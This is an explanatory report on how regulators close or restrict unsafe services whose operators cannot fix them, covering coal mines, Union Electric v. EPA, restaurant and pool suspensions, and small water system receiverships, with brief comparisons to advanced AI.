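# Closing unsafe public services when the operator cannot fix them: precedents and advanced AI

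## What a closure order is, and what it means that an operator cannot remediate

A closure order is a binding instruction from a regulator or court to stop offering a service, temporarily or permanently. Health inspectors issue them to restaurants, mining inspectors to mines, and environmental agencies to plants that handle dangerous waste. Usually the operator removes the hazard and reopens. Regulators call removing the hazard remediation, which is separate from stopping the service.

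Some operators cannot make their service safe. They may have run out of money, have no trained staff, or face a hazard that no one yet knows how to remove. The regulator then has either a closed service with no way to reopen or an open one that it hesitates to close because people depend on it. Governments have begun to face the same problem with artificial intelligence, where a developer may offer a model to the public without a reliable way to prevent dangerous uses. Most of the relevant law is much older and developed in response to physical hazards.

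### From warning to revocation

Closure sits towards the severe end of a range of measures:

- Warning: the regulator describes the problem and asks the operator to correct it.
- Compliance schedule: the regulator sets dated steps for removing the hazard, and the service runs in the meantime.
- Fine: the operator pays for the violation, often by the day.
- Restriction: the regulator narrows the service to fewer users, functions or places without stopping it.
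- Closure: the service stops until the operator meets a reopening condition. In a summary closure it stops before the operator has had a hearing.
- Receivership: a court or agency puts someone else in charge, and the service keeps running.
- Revocation: the operator loses its licence or permit, and with it the right to run the service.

Virginia's gas and oil rules, in the *Enforcement* article of the Virginia Administrative Code, contain much of this range. The state's director can begin with a conference or a warning, then issue a notice of violation with a deadline, then issue a closure order, and finally require the operator to show why it should keep its permit.

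Regulators usually try milder measures first. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) describes enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. The regulator starts with persuasion even at a nuclear power plant, moves up when it fails, and comes back down once the operator reforms. Persuasion comes first because it costs less and because people accept coercion more readily when they have seen gentler methods fail. Current US federal policy takes a similar approach. *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), a memorandum to the enforcement staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts assistance and informal measures ahead of formal enforcement, except in emergencies that involve significant harm or when operators break the law knowingly and repeatedly.

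### The legal trigger

A regulator that wants to skip the early steps usually has to find an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The phrase comes from US federal laws on hazardous waste and contaminated land, and states have written their own versions. The New Hampshire General Court's *Imminent Hazard*, a section of the state's hazardous waste law, lets the state environmental department act on information that the handling of waste "may present an imminent and substantial hazard" to health or the environment. The department can order a facility to stop operating temporarily or permanently. The order takes effect immediately, and the operator must obey it before appealing.

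The department need not wait for an injury or prove that one is coming, because the standard requires only that a danger "may" exist. According to EPA guidance on the equivalent federal power over contaminated sites, courts have accepted threatened or potential harm as endangerment, and a risk of harm may be enough. The standard depends only on the danger, not on the operator's fault or ability to fix the problem.

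Virginia also allows closure without imminent danger. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Closure orders* rule, the director must immediately stop a gas or oil operation, or the relevant part of it, that creates an imminent danger to public health or safety or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. The director may also stop an operation that has missed a deadline for abatement, meaning the correction of a violation. (A neighbouring section of the same article uses "shall" instead of "may", which leaves the director's discretion uncertain.) An operator that cannot remediate will eventually miss such a deadline, however slow the hazard, though the director can extend the deadline for a diligent operator. A closure order lasts until the director determines that the operator has abated everything listed in it. An operator that fails to do so must justify keeping its permit.

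### Why the kind of inability matters

An unwilling operator could remove the hazard but prefers not to. Fines can change that if they are large enough to make compliance cheaper. They do much less when an operator is unable to comply, and the effective remedy then depends on what the operator lacks.

When an operator cannot afford repairs, a fine leaves it with even less money to make them. Lawyers call an operator judgment-proof when its assets are too small for fines or damages to deter it or to pay for the harm. The hazard can be fixed, so the dispute is over who will pay: a buyer, the taxpayer, or a fund that the regulator required the operator to set aside before it began operating.

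A lack of skill or staff is harder to see from outside. Braithwaite thought it was perhaps the most common reason why a regulator's persuasion and penalties both fail with a business. His example is the manager of a nuclear plant who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. That manager has to go, and if the whole management is no better, the company has to lose its licence. Another operator might run the same plant safely, so replacing the operator is a remedy here, while more money may not be.

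Replacing the operator does not help when no method exists for making the service safe, because even a well-funded successor with excellent engineers would face the same hazard. The regulator can stop the service, restrict it to uses that are already safe, or set a deadline and hope that somebody invents a solution in time. Congress set such deadlines for air pollution in 1970, an approach lawyers call technology forcing.

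In practice these conditions overlap, since a company without money cannot hire skilled people. Operators also have a reason to say they can't fix a problem when they don't want to. The federal rules on surface coal mining, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Enforcement* part, deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the operator. An operator that wants more than 90 days to correct a violation must show by "clear and convincing proof" that it qualifies. The qualifying circumstances include strikes, bad weather and court orders, but not lack of money.

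### Whether inability excuses the operator

In US law, hardship can lower a penalty but seldom defeats an order to stop. The clearest example is the federal coal-mining rules, under which no one may cancel a stop order on the ground that the operator is unable to comply. Inability can reduce a fine or shorten a permit suspension, but only if it did not result from a lack of diligence. Virginia repeats the federal wording in its own coal regulations, in a section of the Virginia Administrative Code titled *Inability to comply*.

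A federal inspector can stop a mine without finding the operator at fault. The heavier sanction of suspending or revoking a permit for a pattern of violations requires proof that the operator acted wilfully or through indifference, lack of diligence or lack of reasonable care. An honest operator that cannot comply may therefore have to stop work but keep its permit.

The rule has held in some sympathetic cases. In 1991 an Iowa official asked the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement whether the state could cancel its orders against a coal company that had gone out of business after a county rezoned its land. A state court had found the rezoning improper. The office's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1991) listed excuses from about a decade of cases, including insolvency, a poor coal market, drought and a landowner's threats of violence against a mine's employees, and concluded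 that no cause, however legitimate, was an acceptable excuse. Garland Coal and Mining lost in 1986 after asking only for more time to repair eroded ground because it had no funds. Alpine Construction lost in 1990 after arguing that it had used the best technology available against severe weather. A federal court had explained the policy in 1978, saying that Congress gave operators the choice "to comply or not conduct operations".

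Exceptions are rare and usually involve timing. In a 1981 case, a judge ruled that the inspector should have considered a wildcat strike when extending a mine's deadline, and the mine avoided the stop order.

Strict closure rules are fairly easy to apply to coal mines, because a closed mine's customers can usually buy from another mine. They are harder to apply to an electric utility that serves a whole city.

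### Union Electric v. EPA

Union Electric supplied power to St. Louis and parts of Missouri, Illinois and Iowa. Its three coal-fired plants in the St. Louis area were subject to sulfur dioxide limits in Missouri's clean air plan, which EPA approved in 1972. The company did not challenge the approval within the 30 days allowed and instead obtained temporary exemptions from the state. In 1974 EPA notified it that the plants were in violation. Union Electric then asked a federal appeals court to review the 1972 approval, arguing that compliance had become impossible. It said that low-sulfur coal was too scarce and expensive, and that the available equipment for removing sulfur dioxide from the plants' exhaust was unreliable and would cost more than $500 million. The Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Union Electric Company, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1975) records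 the company's warning that a shutdown would mean "an immediate cessation of civilized life as we know it".

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in 1976, in a narrow decision. The Clean Air Act required EPA to approve any state plan that met eight criteria, and feasibility was not one of them. EPA therefore could not reject a plan on the ground that companies lacked the money or technology to comply. A court reviewing EPA's approval could not set the plan aside for that reason either, no matter when a company raised it. Congress had meant to push polluters into developing controls that did not yet exist. Justice Marshall added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, since a plant that cannot comply can always shut down.

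The ruling did not close a plant. Marshall expressly declined to hold that sources unable to comply "must inevitably be shut down", and he noted that a company could still plead infeasibility before the state agency that writes the plan, in an application for a variance (a temporary exemption), in state court, and when EPA sets a timetable in a compliance order. The Court left open whether infeasibility could be a defence once EPA sued. *Union Electric* is therefore good authority that an operator's inability to comply does not invalidate a safety standard, but weak authority for closing an operator that cannot meet one.

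The plants kept running. A federal trial court found in 1978 that the company could comply only by shutting down, and it barred EPA from enforcing the limits while the company sought a variance. On appeal, Heaney (1979), in *Union Electric Company, Appellee, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Appellant*, reversed that decision, but by then Missouri had granted variances for two of the plants and EPA had paused its own enforcement. EPA argued in the appeal that infeasibility could affect a company's schedule for complying but could not undo the order, which matched the coal-mining pattern. Heaney did not decide whether a polluter with no feasible remedy could keep operating indefinitely. Delay was also easier to tolerate because EPA had concluded that the plants were not preventing the area from meeting the national air standards.

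Two later facts bear on how far to trust an operator's claim that it cannot comply. The company's third plant, Meramec, complied by burning low-sulfur coal, which the company had described as too scarce to obtain, although there may not have been enough for all three plants. The court had also found in 1978 that scrubbers, which strip sulfur dioxide from exhaust, were unreliable, but in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *United States of America v. Ameren Missouri* (2019), the same court found them widely used in the industry. The defendant was the same company under a newer trading name, and the case concerned a different plant, Rush Island. Tomich (2024), in *Midwest coal plant closes, but its ‘pollution debt’ lives on*, reported that Rush Island shut down only in October 2024, seven years after a judge had found the company in violation there. A finding that no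 method exists therefore needs a date, and a regulator needs a way to revisit it.

### What remains and what moves

Residual hazard is any danger that remains after a service stops. A surface mine that has stopped digging, for example, still has its open pit and its ponds of dirty water. Under the federal coal rules, an inspector who finds that a stop order will not fully remove an imminent danger must also order the operator to deal with what is left by a set date. Work to restore the land continues while the mine is shut. An operator with no money can stop mining but may be unable to pay for the work that the inspector orders.

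Displacement is harm that moves to another provider, place or route when a service closes. For example, Justice Powell agreed with the result in *Union Electric* but pointed out that cutting off a city's electricity could damage public health more than dirty air would. He supposed that some government would find a way to keep the plants running, though he found no authority for it in the statute.

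EPA has since written a preference of this kind into its instructions to staff. Hall (2025), in *Implementing National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives Consistently with Executive Orders*, directed them not to shut down energy production or power generation unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to human health or the law expressly requires it. The instruction covers the whole industry, from exploration to distribution, so it protects a facility whether or not anyone would lose power if it closed. Whether a particular closure would displace harm is a question of fact, and one of five to ask about any closure:

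1. What power did the regulator or court use, and what did it have to show?
2. Did the operator lack money, skill and staff, or a known method, or was it simply unwilling?
3. What stopped when the service stopped, and who had been relying on it?
4. What danger remained, and what harm moved elsewhere?
5. How did the matter end?

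## Restaurants, pools and food stores: closing first and holding the hearing afterwards

Health inspectors routinely close restaurants and swimming pools, often before the owner has had a hearing. The owner of a dirty kitchen generally knows how to clean it, so these closures can be short.

The main American template is the *Food Code*, a model that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for restaurants, grocery stores and institutional kitchens. It binds nobody until a state, locality or tribe adopts it. According to DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026), 21 states had adopted the 2022 edition by October 2026. A new edition came out that September, but the changes listed in the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes 2026 Food Code* (2026), such as rules on double gloving and staff illness policies, do not concern closure. The steps below follow the 2022 edition.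 States also adjust the wording. For example, the Virginia Administrative Code's *Summary suspension of a permit* requires the director to find a "substantial and imminent threat to the public health".

### From a sewage backup to reopening

The model code (FDA, 2022) defines an "imminent health hazard" as a significant danger to health that requires immediate correction, or a stop to operations, to prevent injury. The regulator considers how many people could be hurt, how badly and for how long.

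If sewage backs up through the floor drain of a restaurant kitchen, the permit holder must stop serving at once and notify the regulator. The same rule applies after a fire, a flood, a long loss of water or power, the misuse of poisonous materials or the first signs of an outbreak. The permit holder must act when a hazard "may exist", but the regulator must determine that one does exist before suspending a permit. Unaffected areas can stay open, so a large building may not have to close completely. During a long power or water failure, the regulator may also let the restaurant keep operating under an approved emergency plan if the operator acts immediately to control the risk.

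If the owner keeps serving, or an inspector finds the hazard first, the regulator can suspend the permit without warning. The suspension takes effect immediately when an inspector hands a written notice to whoever is in charge or posts it at a public entrance. The notice must include the reasons, the name of an official who takes reinspection requests, and a statement of the right to a hearing.

The owner can then fix the hazard, dispute the suspension, or do both. Once the owner has cleared the drain, cleaned the kitchen and written to the regulator that the hazard is gone, the regulator must reinspect within two business days and, if it agrees, reinstate the permit immediately. To dispute the suspension, the owner has 10 calendar days to request a hearing, which the regulator must hold within five business days of the request, before someone other than the inspector. The request does not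 lift the suspension, but an owner with a simple repair to make could easily reopen before the hearing.

The regulator can give a restaurant up to 72 hours, 10 days or 90 days to fix a lesser violation, depending on its category, and the restaurant stays open in the meantime. Chicago makes a similar distinction. According to *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness*, a restaurant there must fix a "critical" violation while the inspector is still present or lose its licence and close, but it typically gets five days to fix a "serious" one. In 2013 and 2014, inspectors found at least one critical violation in 16.4% of 1,808 ordinary complaint inspections.

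### Why the hearing can wait

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily means holding some kind of hearing first. The exception for dangerous food goes back to a dispute in October 1906, when Chicago health officials told a cold storage company that 47 barrels of poultry it was storing had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. When the company refused, the officials stopped its whole business, with about $2 million of goods in the warehouse, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out.

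In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the company complained that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, and that the city therefore had plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the ordinance. It held that it was largely up to the legislature whether to require notice before destroying unwholesome food, even if the food would keep, and that the owner could sue afterwards. The inspectors' finding would not bind the owner in that lawsuit, and the officials would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

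The holding concerned the seizure and destruction of food. Later courts extended its reasoning to the closing of premises, and in 1976 the Supreme Court supplied a more general test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits. A court deciding what kind of hearing the government owes, and when, considers:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
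- the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

On 19 February 2003 Guy Worthington, a city inspector in Albuquerque, New Mexico, cited the restaurant Paisano's for several violations, including cockroaches. The owner, Rick Camuglia, promised to deal with the insects immediately and invited him back the next morning. When Worthington returned, an exterminator was spraying a pesticide that can be hazardous to people. Worthington said that the back door was open, people were walking in and out, and nobody had covered the food or the tables, but the exterminator said that the building had been empty and no food was exposed. Worthington consulted a supervisor and suspended the permit. A day later he reinspected, found that the staff had thrown out any exposed food and washed the surfaces, and let Paisano's reopen.

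The Tenth Circuit ruled against Camuglia in *Camuglia v. City of Albuquerque* (2006). The court listed the *Mathews* factors but relied mostly on older public health cases, including *North American Cold Storage*. Applying the factors gives the same result. Camuglia lost a day's trade and probably some reputation, since the city faxed the inspection report to local media and reporters turned up that day. The two witnesses disagreed, so there was a real chance of a mistake, and a hearing could have tested their accounts. But a hearing takes days to arrange, and Paisano's would have kept serving meals in the meantime. The supervisor's involvement and the quick reinspection also limited the damage a mistake could do.

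Camuglia did not dispute that a city may close a restaurant before a hearing when the danger is real, but he argued that this danger was not real and that the city therefore owed him a hearing first. The court replied that a hearing is meant to determine whether the government was correct, so the right to an earlier one cannot depend on the answer. Nobody settled how dangerous the kitchen had been. A state pesticide inspector faulted the exterminator for not making clear that people had to stay out for an hour. The inspector found residue on an electrical box and a light fixture but did not test the food surfaces that the staff had washed.

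This approach leaves much of the cost of a mistaken closure with the owner. The court said that Camuglia might have another remedy for an error, but his claim that the closure was arbitrary failed because the inspector's conduct did not "shock the conscience", a very demanding standard. A mistake is easier to accept when the government can undo it, as it can by letting a restaurant reopen. In an earlier case that the court discussed, officials impounded two foxes without notice after a child was scratched at a petting zoo, but held a hearing the next morning, before killing the animals. Chicago could destroy poultry with no hearing at all.

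### How soon the hearing must follow

Constitutional law largely leaves the timing of the hearing to legislatures, whose choices differ. Under most of the laws compared here, the hearing timetable starts only when the operator objects. These include the New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Closing Procedure* (2021), which covers public pools and spas, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Emergency Procedure*, which covers mines. The Guam Code Annotated's *Emergency Orders*, on air pollution, requires the order itself to name a time and place for the hearing, whether or not the polluter asks for one. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Enforcement in cases of emergency*, on air and water pollution, limits how long the order lasts but sets no hearing date.

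| Subject | Source | Hearing | End of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and food stores, model code | FDA | Within 5 business days of a request | When reinspection confirms that the hazard is gone |
| Restaurants, Albuquerque | Tenth Circuit | Within 5 working days of a request | No fixed date |
| Public pools and spas, New Hampshire | New Hampshire Administrative Code | Within 10 days of a written objection | When the state confirms every correction |
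| Mines, New Hampshire | New Hampshire General Court | Within 2 working days of a request | No fixed date |
| Air pollution, Guam | Guam Code Annotated | Within 72 hours, without a request | No fixed date |
| Air and water pollution, Oregon | Oregon Revised Statutes | None set | After 10 days, unless the Governor renews it |

The hearing deadlines have no obvious relation to the size of the danger. New Hampshire's deadline is several days shorter for a mine than for a hotel pool, perhaps because a stopped mine loses more money each day. In Oregon the Governor must direct the order, and under Guam's main power the Governor must agree to it, but a restaurant inspector needs no such approval.

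A quick hearing helps an operator who thinks the inspector got the facts wrong, but does little for one who admits the hazard and cannot remove it. Under the model Food Code, a request for a hearing must show a genuine dispute of fact, and lack of money does not create one. Oregon's time limit is the only rule in the table that requires an order to be reconsidered when the facts have not changed, because the Governor must decide whether to renew it.

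### Whether closure reduces illness

Researchers have studied inspection and grading much more than closure, and the best figures on closure are counts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed more than 111,000 routine pool inspections that 13 states carried out in 2008. *Swimmer, Protect Thyself* reports that 12.1% of them ended in immediate closure. The share was highest at childcare facilities (17.2%) and lowest at water parks (6.4%), which in some states must meet stricter training rules for operators. Training may explain part of that gap, but water parks probably also have more money and staff. *Pool water quality and prevalence of microbes in filter backwash* reports that in 2013 inspectors in 16 local jurisdictions found the wrong level of disinfectant in 11.9% of 64,580 routine inspections. Neither figure shows whether fewer swimmers fell ill as a result.

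A pool can break a standard without being dangerous enough to close. The rules for hotel pools in Spain's Canary Islands set numerical limits for closure, such as a pH below 6.0 or above 9.0. *Prevalence and Control of Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Tourist Facilities* examined 3,962 water samples from 23 tourist facilities there between 2016 and 2019. About 31% of the samples failed at least one standard, but only 6.0% of the sampled installations should have closed under the microbiological limits.

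A hotel pool in Maine failed a routine inspection in January 2022. It had no trained operator, no working disinfectant feeder, no chlorine records and no posted procedures. When an inspector returned on 8 March 2023, after an outbreak among guests, the hotel had corrected only the lack of a trained operator, and had done so less than two weeks earlier. *Pseudomonas Infection Outbreak Associated with a Hotel Swimming Pool* reports that the log for 1 to 5 March held two acceptable chlorine readings where there should have been 15. It is reasonable to think that keeping the pool closed until the hotel had fixed everything would have prevented the outbreak, though a single case cannot prove it.

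The research on restaurants mostly concerns letter grades, which health departments award after inspections and restaurants display to customers. The best-known result comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced grade cards in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and a new set of mandatory illness reports, and could not reproduce the effect. They offered another explanation for the decline, which was that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was statistically insignificant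 when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of southern California. Given the outbreak, that is probably the fairest comparison, so the 20% figure is weak evidence that grading reduces illness.

Evidence from New York City offers somewhat better support. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared salmonella rates in the city with those in the rest of the state before and after the city introduced grades. Relative to the rest of the state, the city's rate fell by 5.3% a year in 2011–2015 compared with 2006–2010. This comparison accounts for trends shared by the city and the rest of the state, but not for other changes that occurred only in the city at about the same time.

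In *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent*, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024) surveyed local health agencies and linked their practices to the number of restaurant outbreaks reported to the CDC. Agencies with good complaint systems detect more outbreaks, and the researchers tried to adjust for this. Figures in Food Safety Magazine for 2016 to 2018 are also evidence for grading. Of 2,608 outbreaks confined to a single state, 1,638 involved food from restaurants, and agencies that used letter grades had the fewest per 1,000 establishments. But agencies choose whether to use grades, and those that do may differ in other ways.

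Grading also differs from closure because it leaves the restaurant open and works by informing customers and giving owners a reason to improve. Health departments could presumably close a dangerous restaurant before and after they introduced grades, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of closure.

The largest set of records on repeat violations comes from Tennessee. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) studied 167,574 inspections there from 1993 to 2000. Restaurants that scored below 60 scored an average of 16 points higher on later inspections. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because an unusually bad day tends to be followed by a more normal one, and the figure does not separate restaurants that had to close from those that stayed open. The study also raised doubts about the scores themselves, because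 restaurants with outbreaks scored no differently on average from restaurants without them, and individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025* started from the same problem, that a simple score is a poor guide to where outbreaks will occur.

The case for closure therefore rests mainly on the fact that a kitchen serving no food cannot make customers ill. It is much less certain that inspectors close the right kitchens, or that those kitchens stay clean after they reopen.

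### When the owner cannot afford the repair

Suppose the sewage backed up because the pipe under the restaurant has collapsed, and the owner cannot pay for a new one. The owner cannot truthfully write the letter that leads to a reinspection, so the suspension continues. The model FDA code sets no end date for it and makes no exception for cost. Regulators can approve a long repair schedule only for minor violations, and only where it creates no health hazard. A hearing officer may modify an order, but would need some reason to think customers would be safe. The owner cannot sell the permit with the business because permits are not transferable, but a buyer with enough money could replace the pipe and apply for a new permit.

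If no buyer appears, the restaurant stays shut. The owner may lose the business and the staff their jobs, but the danger to customers ended when the kitchen stopped serving. Little danger remains in the building, because the regulator can hold any suspect food and order its destruction, though the collapsed pipe will still need attention at some point.

When a restaurant closes, its customers can eat elsewhere, so the regulator never has to choose between a dangerous service and no service. Jones and colleagues report that the United States has 844,000 commercial food establishments serving more than 54 billion meals a year, or about 175 meals a day each. Neighbouring restaurants can absorb that many customers, and they are inspected too, so there is no particular reason to expect diners to face the same danger there. If the owner finds the money for repairs, an inspector can check the new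 pipe and the clean floor in a single visit.

These conditions do not hold everywhere the code applies. The code also covers food banks and the kitchens of institutions such as nursing homes. A remote town may have only one grocery store. Nursing home residents cannot go elsewhere for dinner, so a regulator that closes the kitchen has to make sure someone brings meals in.

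## Small water systems: replacing the operator when the service cannot stop

A house normally has only one water supply, so its occupants can't switch suppliers the way diners can switch restaurants. When a supplier shuts down, its customers lose water for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet, and the fire hydrants may run dry. Unsafe water is often good enough for some of these uses. For example, people can boil water that contains bacteria, or drink bottled water and keep using the tap for the toilet. Shutting off the supply would replace one health hazard with another unless the whole community moved out, and moving is dangerous for people who are old or ill.

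Regulators seldom shut down a failing water supplier. They let it keep operating but require it to warn its customers and fix the problem on a set schedule. A federal court in California took this approach in 1988 with a district that had never treated its water and had exceeded the limits for bacteria and cloudiness throughout the previous year. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Midway Heights County Water District* (1989), the court ordered the district to notify its customers and to begin chlorinating and clarifying the water by set dates. If an operator cannot meet such requirements, the usual remedy is to replace it.

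### Technical, managerial and financial capacity

*Broke and On Their Own* (Walton, 2026) reports that the worst drinking water problems in the United States generally occur in small systems, which serve from a few dozen to a few thousand people. Like large systems, they need a well, pumps, laboratory tests and a trained operator, but they have fewer customers to share the cost. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *2026 Drinking Water Needs Assessment* (Abhold, Altevogt and colleagues, 2026) found that the state's small systems charge an average of $33 a month more than large ones for the same amount of water. Volunteers run many of these systems, and some boards cannot fill their seats or replace aging members.

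American regulators call what these systems lack "capacity", meaning the ability to meet drinking water standards and keep meeting them. It has three parts:

- Technical capacity: a sound water source, working equipment and people who know how to run it.
- Managerial capacity: clear ownership, competent staff and proper contact with customers and regulators.
- Financial capacity: enough income, savings and credit to run the system and replace what wears out.

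In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to keep weak operators from starting up. A state must ensure that each new community water system demonstrates technical, managerial and financial capacity before it begins operating, or the state can lose a fifth of its federal grant for water loans. The rule applies only to systems that started after 1 October 1999, so it did not cover the thousands that already existed. A system can also pass the test and later lose its only qualified operator. A 2024 California law goes further by requiring the state board to set and enforce minimum capacity standards for small community systems.

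An operator that lacks capacity can have trouble getting help to acquire it. *Learning from California's Experience with Small Water System Consolidations* (Green Nylen, Pannu and Kiparsky, 2018) summarises a workshop at which water managers, officials and community advocates described this as a vicious cycle. A small system that breaks the rules often cannot borrow, and it must meet capacity thresholds before it qualifies for a grant to get back into compliance. Even if it gets a grant for a treatment plant, its few customers still have to pay to run the plant every year.

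### United States v. Alisal Water Corp.

Robert and Natholyn Adcock and their companies owned a group of water systems in Monterey County, California, that served about 28,000 people. About 25,000 of them depended on one system, Alco, in Salinas. The other systems ranged from Toro, which served 1,100 people, down to Blackie Road, which served 66.

The federal government sued in January 1997, at the request of the official in charge of drinking water at the state health department. The case eventually covered 232 violations over roughly a decade. Some systems had exceeded the limit for coliform bacteria, a sign of possible contamination. The operators had also skipped tests for lead and copper, failed to warn customers and falsified monitoring reports. *United States v. Alisal Water Corp* (2004), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the false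 results as submitted "at best with gross negligence and at worst with conscious intent to deceive". Witnesses said water from the smaller systems had burned people's skin and upset their stomachs. Because the owners were slow to find and remove contamination, many customers had to boil their water or buy bottled water for long periods.

The trial judge, Jeremy Fogel, concluded that the family lacked the resources and expertise to manage so many systems and had consistently resisted regulators. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, later referred to the owners' "unwillingness or inability to comply" in *United States of America v. Alisal Water Corporation* (2005). The court did not say which it was, and did not need to, because a new owner would solve either problem.

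The government wanted the family to sell every system. The family offered to carry out a list of recommended upgrades but could not afford them. In February 2002 Fogel proposed a quick settlement in which the defendants would sell everything and pay a penalty of only $75,000, and the government would drop a claim that they had hidden assets. The defendants refused. Fogel then put the smaller systems under a receiver, who was to run them and look into selling them. He later ordered their sale. The family kept Alco on condition that it made the upgrades there and let the receiver monitor it.

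The Act does not mention forced sales, but it allows a court to enter "such judgment as protection of public health may require", and the Ninth Circuit read those words as including all of a court's usual powers to devise a remedy. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the sale of Toro, even though that system had complied with the rules since 1994. Fogel thought the family had too many systems to manage, so selling a compliant one would still help.

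The family lost the systems that served about 3,000 people but kept the one that served 25,000. The Ninth Circuit defended this as a compromise between public health and the family's interest in its business, and most of the violations had occurred in the smaller systems. The compromise still left about 90% of the customers with an operator that had falsified test results, and their protection depended on the upgrades and the monitoring.

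### How the owners' assets affected the penalty

The Act allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Fogel put the maximum at about $17 million if every violation had lasted one day, and at more than $400 million if they had lasted longer. (At $25,000 each, 232 violations come to only $5.8 million, so he may have counted them differently.) An accountant Fogel appointed estimated that selling everything the defendants owned would raise $2,025,739, far less than either maximum.

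Just over half of that was in trusts. After a separate trial, Fogel found that the individual defendants had moved assets into the trusts to stop the government from collecting a penalty, so he counted the trusts as money they could use to pay. An operator that looks unable to pay a judgment may have moved its money elsewhere, and in this case it took a second trial to prove that.

The government asked for a $3 million penalty and a plan that would have left the individuals with assets producing $24,071 a year. The defendants argued for $100,000 at most. Fogel set the penalty at $500,000 after weighing the seriousness of the violations, the low penalties in earlier drinking water cases, and the family's means. He then subtracted $300,000 to compensate the owners for the lower price they received when he sold three of the systems to a public body that was not the highest bidder. That left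 $200,000 in cash, about a tenth of what the accountant thought they could raise.

### What happened to the small systems

Fogel ordered the sales in April 2004. The Pajaro/Sunny Mesa Community Services District, which bought five of the systems, ran them under contract until Fogel confirmed the purchase in March 2008. The court's *Order Discharging Receiver and Terminating Proceedings* (2013) ended the receivership about 11 years after it began.

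Even then the transfer was incomplete, because the sale documents had not properly described two parcels of land. The county kept sending the tax bills to Alco, nobody paid them, and in 2015 the county's agent auctioned both parcels to an outside bidder. In *USA, et al v. Alisal Water Corp, et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California corrected the 2008 order so that it clearly covered the land, and left the disputes over the auction to the state courts. The customers of the five systems had a new operator throughout these delays, so the delays probably had little effect on them.

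San Jerardo, another of the systems, served 194 people and needed an entirely new water system as well as a new operator. The county expected to pay for the new system almost wholly with grants. While it waited, it was spending about $13,000 a month on temporary filters, or roughly $67 per resident, according to an earlier order in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In its *Order Extending Receivership Through May 31, 2011*, the court extended the receivership at San Jerardo partly because that might make the grants easier to obtain.

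### When the receiver fails

The Washington State Department of Health's *Receivership for Drinking Water Systems* describes a receiver as a last resort, after phone calls, site visits, technical help, orders and penalties have failed. How well the system is run after that depends largely on whom the court appoints.

In November 1979 a federal court ordered Alder Creek Water Company, a small supplier in Oregon, to take specific steps to make its water safe. The company repeatedly disobeyed, and in September 1980 the court handed it to a receiver, Gene Ginther, who ran it for almost two years without bringing it into compliance. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Alder Creek Water Co* (1983) reports the court's view that Ginther made a promising start but became preoccupied with benefits to his own engineering firm, which he had hired to help run the company, and that he kept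 poor records of his time.

Ginther's firm earned $29,850 from EPA contracts connected to the receivership, and he took $34,395 from the water company's account. He then billed the court for another $154,283, more than twice the $72,000 that the company's entire assets sold for. The court refused to pay him any more.

The customers had meanwhile formed an association, joined the lawsuit and helped set up a public body, the Alder Creek Water Authority. The court made the authority the new receiver in 1982 and sold it the system. According to the appeals court's account in the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Alder Creek Water Co* (1987), the authority then hired consultants, sold bonds, tested the water regularly and reached compliance within four months, and customers donated time and money.

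Ginther and the authority took over the same pipes, so a competent operator could remove the hazard by known methods. That may not be true of an AI model whose own developer cannot make it safe. Unlike Ginther, the authority could borrow in its own name, and the people behind it drank the water. The case shows that a court can remove a bad operator and still not get safe water, but one case is not enough to tell which of the authority's advantages mattered most.

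Penalties had almost no effect on the outcome. The company and its president had committed 1,064 violations and paid $6,200, or less than $6 per violation. The president appealed to get the company back but lost, mainly because nobody had asked for the sale to be put on hold and the court saw no fair way to undo it.

State courts also appoint receivers. In October 2023, a California court appointed one for Big Basin Water Company, which had suffered outages and chronic shortages in the mountains of Santa Cruz County. The California State Water Board's *Court grants board's request to appoint receiver to troubled drinking water system* reports that the owners were "unwilling or unable" to find solutions for the company's 540 connections. The receiver took over only the drinking water system, while the owners continued to run the company's wastewater plant.

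### EPA's emergency power

A receiver was appointed five years after the lawsuit against the Adcocks. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act gives EPA a faster route that does not require a violation. EPA may act when it learns that a contaminant in a water supply, or likely to enter one, "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, almost the same wording as in the hazardous waste laws. It can issue orders itself or go to court, and it can make whoever caused the danger provide an alternative water supply.

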